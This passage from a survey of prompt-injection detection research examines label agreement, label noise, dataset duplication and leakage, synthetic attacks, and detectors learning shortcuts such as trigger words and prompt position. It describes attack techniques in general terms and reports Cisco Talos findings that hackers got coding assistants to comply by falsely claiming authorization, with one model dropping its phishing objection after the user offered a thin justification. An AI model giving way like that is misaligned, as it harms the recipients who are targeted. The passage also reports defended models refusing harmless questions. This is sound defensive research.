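These rules help labellers to be consistent, but they don't show that six is the correct number of classes. Damianakis and Psounis call the six-class division a heuristic and say that merging social engineering with scenario framing would also make sense, though it would lose the difference between a reason and a situation. They point out that none of the 1,488 categories they examined needed a seventh class. This is only modest support for the division, because they did the sorting themselves and the classes are broad.

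### How well the labels agree

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the 8,663 attacks one at a time. Its instructions contained the definition of every technique, the six tests and the boundary rules, and required it to quote the words that justified each label. To check the results, the first author practised on 20 attacks and then labelled another 300 without seeing the model's labels or the source of each attack. Damianakis and Psounis also ran the model twice on 64 attacks to measure how often its labels matched.

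| Comparison | Measure | Classes | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and author, 300 attacks | Micro-F1 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Model and author, 300 attacks | Identical sets of labels | 87% | 56% |
| Model and author, 300 attacks | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Two runs of the model, 64 attacks | Micro-F1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Two runs of the model, 64 attacks | Identical sets of labels | 94% | 83% |

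Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The version used here gives partial credit when two labellers' sets of labels overlap.

A micro-F1 of 0.92 seems hard to square with identical technique labels on only 56% of attacks. The explanation is that most attacks have several techniques, and one error is enough to make two sets differ. The model assigned about 3.5 techniques per attack in the 64-attack sample. On the 300 attacks, its precision was 0.90 and its recall was 0.94. If the average of 3.5 holds there too, this works out at roughly 0.35 extra labels and 0.2 missing ones per attack, or 0.55 errors. If those errors fell at random, the share of attacks with none would be

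e^(−0.55) ≈ 0.58

which is close to the 56% observed. The labels are therefore good enough to estimate how common a technique is, but much less dependable as a full description of any one attack.

The boundary rules seem to work. Damianakis and Psounis chose four difficult boundaries in advance, including the one between authority in prose and authority in formatting, and found only two attacks that the model and the author had placed on opposite sides. A bigger difference was that the model applied some labels more often. It labelled 110 of the 300 attacks as obfuscation, compared with the author's 100, and 142 as social engineering, compared with the author's 131.

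The results show that a model given the full rules can apply them much as a person who helped write them does. They don't show how well two people would agree, because there was only one human labeller. Two people who had only read the rules might interpret them differently.

Some other studies did compare human labellers. They usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

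kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a label is very common. In the PIAtlas check, the model and the author agreed about instruction manipulation on 299 of the 300 attacks, or 99.7%. But both gave that label to nearly every attack, so they would agree on 95.8% of attacks by chance, and kappa is 0.92.

Iyer and colleagues come closest to measuring human agreement on techniques. Two experts independently classified 115 attacks and chose the same category, out of 507 at the finest level, for 70.4% of them (kappa 0.70). On the team's coarser grid of 24 cells, which combines four targets with six types of technique, the experts agreed 86.1% of the time (kappa 0.84). Agreement on the grid rose to 89.6% after they discussed their differences.

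The experts mostly disagreed about how specific the label should be. In 29 of the 34 cases where they chose different fine categories, one had accepted the category proposed by Google's Gemini model and the other wanted a narrower, related one. Other disagreements were harder to resolve, such as whether some attempts to extract a system prompt worked by manipulating instructions or by disguising them.

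These figures probably overstate how well people would agree on raw prompts. Both experts were checking a category that Gemini had already suggested, which would tend to make their answers more alike. They also worked from research papers that explained what each attack does, whereas a labeller with only a prompt has to work that out. Two language models agreed with each other somewhat less often than the two experts did. When Iyer and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reclassify 200 attacks, it matched Gemini's fine category 63% of the time and its grid cell 80.5% of the time.

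Broad categories can make agreement easier or harder. In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), six language models sorted jailbreak prompts into categories that mostly describe the attacker's goal. Their overall agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was only 0.053, which the paper attributes partly to the large number of categories and the way it set up the calculation. Agreement was 0.60 or higher on narrow categories such as keylogging and phishing, but 0.37 on the vague category of malware.

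Ordinary cybersecurity has the same difficulty, even though its vocabulary is mature. *CTI2TTP* (2026) had people label the attack techniques described in sentences from threat reports, and agreement between them (kappa) was between 0.74 and 0.76. When a sentence described two actions, the labellers sometimes disagreed about which was the main one. They also disagreed about whether to label a technique that a sentence implied but did not name.

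People seem to agree more readily about what an attack did. For *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, three people read records of agents under attack and judged whether each agent had complied, had recognised the injection and refused, or was unaffected. Their average kappa was 0.85. Comparing kappas across different tasks is risky, but the result makes sense because an agent's actions are recorded, while an attacker's method often has to be inferred. None of these studies had two people independently label raw prompts by technique, so how well people agree on that task is unknown.

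### What wrong labels do to a score

Labelling errors distort test results even when the classifier is right. Suppose that a detector's true accuracy is a, and that a share e of the test labels is wrong at random. The test counts the detector as correct when both it and the label are right, and also when both are wrong, since there are only two labels to choose from:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

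For a detector that is 98% accurate, tested on labels of which 8% are wrong, this gives

0.98 × 0.92 + 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.9032

or about 90.3%. The detector makes mistakes on 2% of prompts but appears to make them on nearly 10%.

A perfect detector would score only 92% on the same test. Its lead over the 98% detector shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.7. That is about two prompts on a test set as small as deepset's, which has 116, so a developer could easily choose the worse detector.

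If the developer knows the error rate, the formula can run backwards:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

But a wrong estimate of the label error rate also makes the detector's calculated accuracy wrong. If 8% of those labels were wrong and someone assumed only 5% were, they would calculate an accuracy of 94.8% for a detector whose true accuracy was 98%.

The distortion is much worse when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks and the rest are harmless, and that only 1% of each group is mislabelled. Then 99 attacks and 99 harmless prompts have the label "attack". A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 real attacks, so its measured recall would be 99 out of 198, or 50%. The same problem affects rare techniques, because even a few other attacks mislabelled as one of them can outnumber its genuine examples.

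Random labelling errors do less harm in training, at least in theory. If a prompt has a probability p of being an attack, and a random share e of labels is wrong, the score that minimises cross-entropy is p(1 − 2e) + e. With 8% of labels wrong, a prompt that should score 0.99 gets 0.912 and one that should score 0.999 gets 0.919. Both are still far above 0.5, so a classifier with enough data would make the same decisions at that threshold. But a developer who can accept very few false alarms needs a much higher threshold, and the errors reduce the differences between the scores it has to separate. Real training sets are also limited, so wrong labels leave the classifier with fewer correct examples of each technique.

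Labelling errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones because a classifier can learn them and still score well if the test labels contain the same errors. If a labeller always classes prompts with fake system labels as social engineering, more examples from that labeller will reinforce the mistake. If 8% of labels were wrong at random, no detector could be expected to score above 92%. A score of 99% on a large test set would therefore mean either that fewer labels were wrong or that the classifier had learned the labeller's mistakes.

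The labellers' disagreement over techniques also makes classifier scores hard to interpret. A classifier that copied Claude's PIAtlas labels perfectly would match the author's complete set of techniques on only about 56% of attacks. If a second classifier matched the author's labels on 60%, it might be better at recognising techniques, or only closer to one person's habits. Finding out which is true would take more human labellers.

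A small sample of human labels can correct some of the error in estimates of how common each class is. Damianakis and Psounis used the author's 300 labels to adjust their estimates. The largest changes were in their sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack an email assistant, where the share of attacks with social engineering fell from 66.6% to 59.3% and the share with obfuscation from 68.7% to 63.2%. This kind of correction works for overall shares, but it does not identify which individual labels are wrong, so a classifier trained on those labels would still learn from the errors.

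## The shortage of clean and varied training data

Developers who train classifiers are short of useful examples, even though researchers have published hundreds of thousands of attack prompts. Most of these prompts come from a few contests, and many are copies or slight variations of each other.

### What the large collections contain

The largest collections of adversarial prompts hold hundreds of thousands of examples, but the datasets they draw on can contain many duplicates. In *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) released a database of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14. Damianakis and Psounis built PICorpus, a prompt injection collection of similar size, from twenty datasets with 868,374 records in total. Of these, 423,876 (48.8%) were exact copies of others, which left 444,498 distinct records. One family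 of datasets, TaskTracker, shrank from 321,888 rows to 4,190.

| Source | Distinct records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf and Mosscap, password games run by the security company Lakera | 221,900 | 49.9% |
| LLMail-Inject, the contest to attack an email assistant | 148,514 | 33.4% |
| SaTML CTF, a 2024 contest | 47,682 | 10.7% |
| SPML, a set of direct injections | 12,541 | 2.8% |
| The other 15 datasets | 13,861 | 3.1% |

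Two distinct records can still be the same attack with a different request in it. Damianakis and Psounis therefore extracted templates where they could, meaning the reusable wording of an attack with the specific request removed. They found 63,529 templates, of which 58,866 came from LLMail-Inject and only 4,663 from everything else. (They kept the records from the password games, the SaTML contest and SPML whole, so the number of templates in those is unknown.)

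Even the 4,663 templates are less varied than their count suggests. Of these, 2,000 come from Agent Security Bench and consist of five wordings, each repeated with 400 different tool names.

### Why near-duplicates add little

Once a classifier has learned to label a prompt correctly, its loss on a near-copy is close to zero, so the copy barely changes the weights. But the copies still count towards the total loss, so 400 versions of one wording can outweigh a single example of a rare technique.

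Copies also make a test set less informative than its size suggests. Statisticians use this formula for data that comes in groups of similar items:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number in each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Agent Security Bench has 2,000 templates in groups of 400. If ρ were 0.9, testing a detector on all of them would estimate its recall about as precisely as testing it on six unrelated attacks.

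In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) compared the effects of more training data and more varied training data. Akhi generated 5,441 prompts from templates, trained a classifier on some of them, and tested it on a set that included three types of attack missing from the training data. Accuracy was 76.2% with a quarter of the training prompts and 75.5% with all of them, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Akhi then added 24 training examples of the two larger missing types (attacks in encoded text and attacks split into pieces). On a test set limited to those two types and harmless prompts, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%.

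### How duplicates leak into the test set

Near-duplicates do more damage when some land in the training set and others in the test set, because the classifier then gets credit for recognising what it has already seen. If a share d of test prompts have near-copies in the training data, then

measured accuracy = d × (accuracy on copies) + (1 − d) × (accuracy on new prompts)

If 70% of a test set were copies of training prompts, a detector that labeled every copy and 75% of the new prompts correctly would score 92.5%. In Akhi's random split, about 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, every type of attack appeared in both the training and test sets, and the classifier scored 100%.

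The formula predicts that scores should rise linearly as more of the test set leaks. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) measured the effect of leakage on classifiers that look for vulnerabilities in program code. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose almost linearly as the share of test examples added to the training data went from 0% to 100%. The paper also reviewed LLM security research and found possible leakage in 57% of the papers.

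A developer can check for leakage before training. In *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, Narendra (2026) compared each candidate dataset with all the others of its kind. One check counted prompts that shared a run of 13 words with another dataset, and the other used an encoder to count prompts that were very close in meaning to a prompt in another dataset. Narendra rejected any dataset in which either check flagged more than 5% of prompts. AdvBench, a popular list of harmful requests, shared few long runs of words with other datasets, but about 15% of its prompts closely paraphrased prompts in those datasets. The 14 remaining datasets had almost no overlap with each other, although these checks do not detect repetition within a single dataset.

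Holding out a whole dataset for testing does not prevent leakage if its contents also appear in the training data. In PICorpus, SEP has 544 templates, and 542 of them also appear in TaskTracker. A classifier trained on TaskTracker and tested on SEP would be tested almost entirely on templates from its training data.

Leakage can also happen earlier, when a language model is pretrained on web text. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial detector, argues that public injection datasets almost certainly appear in the pretraining data of every detector built on a modern foundation model. This is plausible for recent LLM judges, but it can't be true of the many detectors based on DeBERTa-v3, which Microsoft released in 2021, before these datasets existed.

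### An audit by a company that sells detectors

In HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), the company's researchers rated twelve public datasets. They recommended four, advised caution with two and rejected six. By their figures, the six rejected datasets contain about 1.95 million rows and the four recommended ones about 70,000. (One of the rejected datasets is a repackaged copy of another.)

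HiddenLayer had three main complaints about the datasets. Many of the attacks are old and weak, so current detectors already recognise them. Some datasets label a toxic or political request as an attack even though it uses no attack technique. Contest attacks also have narrow goals. Many of the 602,000 rows from the HackAPrompt competition try to make a model print "I have been PWNED", and HiddenLayer thinks focusing on them produces a detector for that phrase. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) also criticises contest data, warning that a detector can do well on puzzle-like attacks and still miss realistic attempts to steal data.

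HiddenLayer sells detectors and security testing and ends its post by recommending companies like itself, so it has a commercial reason to judge free data inadequate. Its ratings are also professional opinions, and it applies its criteria unevenly. For example, it marks HackAPrompt down for lacking labels, but two of the four datasets it recommends have no labels either.

HiddenLayer ran one experiment to check its ratings. It sent samples from four of the datasets to three language models and measured how often the models refused. They refused HackAPrompt prompts less often than attacks from the datasets HiddenLayer rated more highly, which it takes as a sign that the HackAPrompt attacks are harmless. But it concedes that models also rarely refuse the strongest attacks, because those succeed, so one would have to read the responses to tell the two cases apart.

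Others have also found unreliable labels. HiddenLayer rejected one dataset of 535,000 rows partly because the prompts marked as harmless were not reliably harmless. *JavelinGuard* (2025), a paper about another commercial detector, disputes the WildGuardTest benchmark's labeling of one prompt as a jailbreak. The prompt asks for help translating a historical novel for a class, but wraps the request in a role-play and tells the model to override all previous requests. *JavelinGuard* calls the label an error because the purpose is academic, though someone who defines jailbreaks by their wording could defend the label.

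### Does a failed attack count?

Most contest submissions fail. In LLMail-Inject, 2,027 of the 148,514 distinct submissions (1.4%) achieved their goal, and in the SaTML contest 2,354 of 47,682 (4.9%) did. If only successful attacks counted as positive examples, these two contests would supply 4,381 attacks (2.2%) instead of 196,196.

Failed attacks should usually still be labelled as attacks in training data for detection. A classifier has to label a prompt before the model responds, and whether an attack succeeds depends on things outside the text, including the target model, its other defences and chance. Some LLMail-Inject submissions may have failed because the contest's own classifiers caught them, and labelling these as harmless would train a new classifier to miss attacks that earlier ones detected.

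Labelling every contest submission as an attack is also wrong. Damianakis and Psounis warn that some submissions are not attacks, especially in Mosscap. A player might start with a greeting or an ordinary question to see how the chatbot responds. A classifier trained to flag those messages would raise false alarms when real users send them.

Records of whether an attack succeeded are unreliable. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) checked 300 results from the benchmark Open-Prompt-Injection and found that the model had followed the injection in 293 cases, not the 211 officially labelled. Datasets can also overcount successes. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) re-examined responses that four jailbreak datasets had recorded as successes, and judged a substantial share of them invalid because they were inaccurate, off the subject or badly structured. Those are disagreements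 between two scoring methods, and nobody independently decided which was right. A jailbreak may also still be harmful even if the answer it produces is useless.

It would be better to record separately whether a prompt was an attempted attack and whether it worked. Developers could then train on all attempts and still measure recall on the successful ones, which matter most to a defender. Technique labels don't depend on the outcome, because a failed attack still uses its techniques.

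### Rare techniques

The table shows how often each PIAtlas class appears in the 4,663 benchmark templates, which Damianakis and Psounis call "curated", and in a sample of 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject. A template can belong to several classes.

| Class | Curated templates | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Structural spoofing | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| Social engineering | 29.5% | 66.6% |
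| Scenario framing | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Output coercion | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Obfuscation | 5.4% | 68.7% |

Only 252 curated templates use obfuscation, and they have to cover eight techniques. Splitting them between training and testing may leave only a few examples of some techniques in each set. Damianakis and Psounis stress that how often each class appears reflects what the dataset creators chose to write, not how dangerous the class is.

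Individual benchmarks are even narrower. The agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to test defences (AgentDojo, InjecAgent, Agent Security Bench and AgentDyn) each contain two to four of the six classes. None has a template with scenario framing, so a classifier trained only on them would have no examples of injections that give the model a new persona. Only two sources contain injections from all six classes, and they have just 154 and 20 templates.

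The LLMail-Inject column shows attacks written against working defences, which included classifiers, an LLM judge and a method that marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. Contestants could submit an attack, see whether it got past the defences, and try again. They disguised their text and imitated trusted formatting far more often than the people who wrote the benchmarks did.

The size of the difference depends partly on how Damianakis and Psounis chose the data. Agent Security Bench makes up 43% of the curated templates and has almost no obfuscation. Without it, the share of curated templates that use obfuscation rises from 5.4% to about 9%, still far below the 68.7% for LLMail-Inject. The LLMail-Inject sample comes from roughly the first half of the contest's first phase, plus every submission recorded as having triggered the email tool, so it overrepresents partly successful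 attacks. Correcting the labels using the first author's own labels still leaves a gap in obfuscation of 58.6 percentage points. LLMail-Inject is also only one contest and may not be typical of attacks elsewhere.

Publicly disclosed attacks on real products look more like the curated data in this respect. Damianakis and Psounis analysed 13 of them and found obfuscation in only one, or two if documented variants count. In many of these incidents, the attacker used plain text but found an ingenious way to deliver it or hide it from human readers. Thirteen incidents are too few to estimate frequencies, but they suggest that a training set needs plain attacks as well as obfuscated ones.

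### Private logs and real attackers

Companies hold the best evidence of what attackers write. Lakera has over 40 million submissions to its game Gandalf, most of which it has not released. Releasing more would probably help less than one might expect from so many submissions, because all the players are trying to extract a password. HiddenLayer rejected the public Mosscap data because its objective was narrow and it repeated itself often. Companies also have security reasons to keep their best examples private, and HiddenLayer says it does not want to give attackers truly dangerous prompts.

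Attackers occasionally publish their own logs by mistake. In *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), Cisco Talos analysed prompt histories from people who had used AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini for hacking and fraud. The hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, Axios reported in *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos found that users usually got the model to comply by simply saying they were allowed to do what they were asking for. They claimed to own the machines they were targeting, or described their work as a security contest or bug bounty. Some split a risky job across several sessions and files, and one group replaced malicious-sounding words with neutral ones. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. In one case, a model at first described a bulk email campaign as close to phishing, but withdrew the objection after the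 user claimed that the recipients had once been members of the user's website.

These users were misusing their own assistants, so their prompts were closer to jailbreaks than to injections into someone else's application. People who leave their logs exposed may also be less careful than other attackers. Still, the contrast with LLMail-Inject makes sense, because its contestants had to get past classifiers, whereas Talos's hackers mostly had to get a model to comply, and a plain claim was often enough.

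Those claims are hard to use as training data because an administrator testing a company's own server could truthfully make them. A classifier that saw them only in attacks would learn to flag honest administrators, while one that saw them only in harmless requests would learn to ignore the most common method that Talos saw.

### Other languages and long conversations

Damianakis and Psounis say that English is over-represented in PICorpus. Narendra's 14 datasets and *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark by Shire and Kim (2026), are in English. deepset's 662 prompts include some in German and French. HiddenLayer recommends a set of 1,000 injections in mostly European languages, although it calls the attacks short and simple.

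With so little data, developers can hardly measure the problem. Akhi's test set has eight attacks and eight harmless prompts in other languages. Protect AI's newer detector got three of the eight harmless ones wrong, but with a sample that small, its true error rate could be far higher or lower. Translated attacks alone don't fix the shortage. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), for example, tests detectors on attacks translated into Zulu. If a classifier's training data contained Zulu only in attacks, it could learn to flag anyone who writes in Zulu.

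Attacks spread over a conversation are missing because most datasets have one prompt and one label per row, and each message in a long attack may be harmless by itself. The hackers who split their work across sessions sent messages of this kind. Someone has to label the whole conversation and perhaps mark where it became an attack. The conversation also depends on the model's replies, so a dialogue recorded with one model might have gone differently with another. PIDS-Bench leaves out multi-turn attacks, and Damianakis and Psounis label each turn separately.

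### Realistic harmless prompts

Harmless text is easy to find in bulk, but a classifier learns little from harmless prompts that look nothing like attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* criticizes popular datasets because their harmless examples are often greetings or simple factual questions. Real users also paste in emails full of instructions, ask about security and tell a model to disregard what they said before.

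Attack benchmarks often have very few harmless examples. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) used 992 attacks from InjecAgent but only 16 harmless cases. LLMail-Inject had no harmless emails, so they used a language model to rewrite 272 attack emails without the injection. This produced closely matched pairs, but the harmless emails are rewritten contest entries, not real mail.

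A small harmless set can't show that a detector has a low false positive rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless prompts, the highest rate that is still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a classifier raises no false alarms on 16 harmless prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is still 17%. For the 56 harmless prompts in deepset's test set, the limit would be about 5%. For evidence that the rate is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 harmless prompts that resemble the application's real traffic, with no false alarms on any of them.

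Shire and Kim tested whether developers can write the missing harmless prompts themselves. They trained classifiers with additional, invented harmless examples that resembled attacks, then tested them on two kinds of difficult harmless prompt. False alarms almost disappeared on prompts created for the benchmark, but most remained on security-related prompts from public collections, where adding more invented examples did not help.

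One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. They chose those prompts to be difficult, so a third is not an estimate of the false alarm rate in ordinary use. They did not test whether training on harmless prompts from similar public sources would solve the problem.

### Synthetic attacks

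Developers can also generate the attacks they lack, most easily by combining existing jailbreak strategies with harmful requests. N strategies and M requests give N × M prompts. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied each of 912 strategies from a public collection to 125 requests, which produced 114,000 prompts from only 1,037 strategies and requests.

The combinations are still useful, because if a tactic appears only with requests about malware, a classifier can score well by recognising malware. Seeing the tactic with 125 requests makes that harder. *Beyond AUROC* reports that every prompt in one released set of attacks had the same underlying request and that little varied except a string of characters at the end. The researchers rebuilt the set with 850 different requests to test whether detectors could recognise the attack with other requests.

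To test a classifier on new tactics, a developer splitting a combined dataset has to keep every prompt that uses those tactics out of training. If the developer instead puts a random 10% of the 114,000 prompts in the test set, a given tactic would be new to the classifier only if all 125 of its prompts landed there. The probability of that is about 0.1^125, which is effectively zero.

Synthetic examples can fill a specific gap quickly, as Akhi's 24 additional attacks did. They raised detection even of encoded attacks whose introductory phrases and encodings differed from those in the training examples. But the training data contained no harmless encoded text, so the classifier learned to treat encoding as an attack. On a separate set of harmless encoded prompts, the share it correctly let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. Adding harmless encoded prompts to the training data might correct this,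 but Akhi left that for future work.

Performance on attacks written by people was much worse. Without the 24 additions, Akhi's classifier caught only 22.2% of the 60 injections in deepset's test set. Protect AI's two detectors caught 36.7% and 41.7%, while deepset's own detector, which was trained on the same dataset, caught 98.3%. Differing definitions may explain some of this gap. HiddenLayer says that most of deepset's injections are attempts to provoke politically biased statements, and few of Akhi's synthetic attacks are obviously similar.

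Attention Tracker measures how much attention a language model pays to its instructions compared with the other text it reads. Its developers also used synthetic examples to choose which parts of the model to measure, and reported that the choice worked on other datasets without retraining. Kawasaki and Lee tested it on 51 samples from AgentDojo, which places injections in the data that agents read while doing tasks such as banking. It did little better than chance with most of the models they tried. They blame the long, structured outputs of the agents' tools. A revised version did better on agent benchmarks, but they concluded that it needed training data from the application where it would run.

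Synthetic data can still be a good foundation when designed for a well-defined task. Anthropic, for instance, trained its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic prompts generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. But neither Akhi's experiment nor Kawasaki and Lee's isolates what synthetic attacks add to real ones. To measure this, a developer would train the same classifier on real attacks with and without the synthetic ones, then test both versions on human-written attacks from a source not used in training.

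## Cues learned in place of the attack: trigger words, position and topic

After training on 24 more examples, Akhi's classifier treated almost any encoded text as an attack. It had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't make a prompt an attack. The tendency of trained models to rely on such features is called shortcut learning. Researchers studying defences against prompt injection have mostly looked for shortcuts based on words common in attacks and on the text's position, topic and format.

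### Why training rewards shortcuts

The training loss depends only on the score the classifier gives to the correct label, so the classifier can lower it by using any feature that separates the classes. Suppose that half the training prompts are attacks, and that the word "ignore" appears in 40% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless prompts. Attacks then make up 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.01), or 98%, of the prompts containing the word. A classifier using only this word could cut its average loss from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.55. It would also give an attack score of 0.98 to a programmer's question about how to ignore a compiler warning.

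That score is badly wrong in ordinary use. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and attackers and other users each use "ignore" as often as before, only 4% of the prompts containing the word are attacks.

Once a shortcut correctly labels most training prompts, the loss on them is small, and learning anything else would reduce it only slightly. Test prompts from the same sources usually contain the same shortcut, so the test score stays high. Some features reveal which dataset a prompt came from.

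Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe this using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They expect a shortcut when a surface feature φ of a prompt x is far more informative about the label z than the prompt's intent is:

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

A classifier can learn a surface feature in place of the intent if the feature predicts the label nearly as well and is easier to recognise. The feature can't predict the label better than the intent does, provided the labels are correct, because correct labels are determined by the intent.

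Li and colleagues tested three hypotheses about harmless prompts:

- Position: a defended model is more likely to reject a task that comes later in the prompt.
- Trigger words: it is more likely to reject a prompt containing words common in attacks.
- Topic: it does worse on subjects missing from the defence's training data.

Li and colleagues used two language models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with no defence and with two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, which fine-tune the model to follow trusted instructions and disregard injected ones. They also tested five separate detectors, but only for trigger words, so the position and topic results apply only to fine-tuned language models.

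### Position

To test position, Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless questions in each prompt and asked for answers to both. The questions came from MMLU (57 academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science) and AIME (a mathematics competition). They counted any reply from which they could not extract an answer as a refusal, including garbled replies. The table shows the MMLU results.

| Model | Refusals, first question | Refusals, second question | Accuracy, first question | Accuracy, second question |
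|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

On GPQA, the defended models refused 4% to 14% of first questions and 34% to 74% of second ones. The AIME results are less informative because even the undefended models got every problem wrong.

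Part of the effect in Llama 3 may be intended behaviour. Its prompts put the first question in the user's message and the second in a separate field marked as input. StruQ trains models to prioritise instructions over a separate data field, and SecAlign builds on the same idea, so a defended model might well skip a question there. But Mistral's prompts put both questions in one block, and its refusals rose just as sharply.

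The comparison with undefended models is less certain because the main text says that all models took both kinds of test, while the appendix says that the undefended models answered each question in a separate prompt. In a further experiment that avoids this problem, Li and colleagues gave 173 prompts of five questions each to the undefended and StruQ versions of Mistral. The undefended version's response rate stayed steady across the five questions, while the StruQ version's dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

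Position can also mislead a separate classifier. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes that monitor agents in AgentDojo's simulated applications. In the standard training data for these probes, the positive examples are moments when an agent has just read injected text, and the negative examples are other moments from the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore differ in when they occur and how much the agent has just read, as well as in whether it has just read an injection.

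Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers describing the conversation, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool output. It never received the text or the model's activations, yet its AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, close to that of the probes. With only the four numbers describing position, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.86.

They then compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without an injection. Across six language models, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these twins at a threshold of 0.5. The probes had also learned something about injections, since they usually scored an attack above its twin (median AUC 0.87).

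### Topic

Li and colleagues planned to compare harmless tasks on topics inside and outside the defences' training data, but they did not make that split. Instead, they averaged accuracy over the three question sets, whose subjects are far from the defences' training data. Llama 3's average fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% and 10.1%. (They give the drop for Llama 3 with SecAlign as 3.1 percentage points, but the two averages differ by 9.2.)

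These losses can't be attributed to topic because they probably include the effect of position. The appendix describes the questions as single tasks, but three of the four defended averages match those from the two-question test to within a tenth of a point.

The first questions in the two-question test are a better measure of the damage. On MMLU, the defended models scored 8 to 16 points lower on these questions than the undefended models. On GPQA, they scored between 6 points lower and 2 points higher. Even the MMLU loss may have little to do with topic. Llama 3 wrote much shorter answers after StruQ training, which would hurt its reasoning on any subject, and Li and colleagues did not compare it with a model fine-tuned on unrelated data.

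The evidence of a topic cue is better for a separate detector, Prompt Guard 2. In *Confidently Wrong*, the detector's scores depended more on how harmful a request was than on whether it was an injection.

### Trigger words and over-defence

Over-defence means flagging harmless prompts because they resemble attacks. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure one form of it, false alarms on harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks. They made it in four steps:

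1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher in the attacks.
2. GPT-4o-mini and then three people with security expertise removed words that had no particular link to attacks, which left 113.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the words, 113 sentences of each kind.
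4. The model checked the 339 sentences for possible injections, and people reviewed them.

A question about whether to ignore a warning in one's code is a typical harmless use of a trigger word. Protect AI's second detector classified that question as an injection, and its attention weights were concentrated on "ignore".

The table gives Li and Liu's 2024 results, with attack detection averaged over two other benchmarks.

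| System | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| FMOPS | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| Protect AI, second version | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own detector | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

Every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. This makes 50%, which Li and Liu treat as the score for random guessing, a poor baseline. Llama Guard 3, a general content filter, gets close to a perfect score but misses most attacks.

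Li and colleagues tested the effect of trigger words using the NotInject sentences with three trigger words. They compared the share of these sentences that were flagged with the share for about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts. They then deleted the trigger words and tested the sentences again.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | With three trigger words | With those words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
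| Protect AI, second version | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues' experiment does not support their claim that inserting a single trigger word raises false refusals by 40 to 50 percentage points, because the sentences have three trigger words each and also differ from the ordinary prompts in other ways. Deleting the trigger words was more informative. It removed 30 points of the 40-point increase for Protect AI's detector, which does seem to rely heavily on the words themselves, but only 11 of 49 for Lakera Guard.

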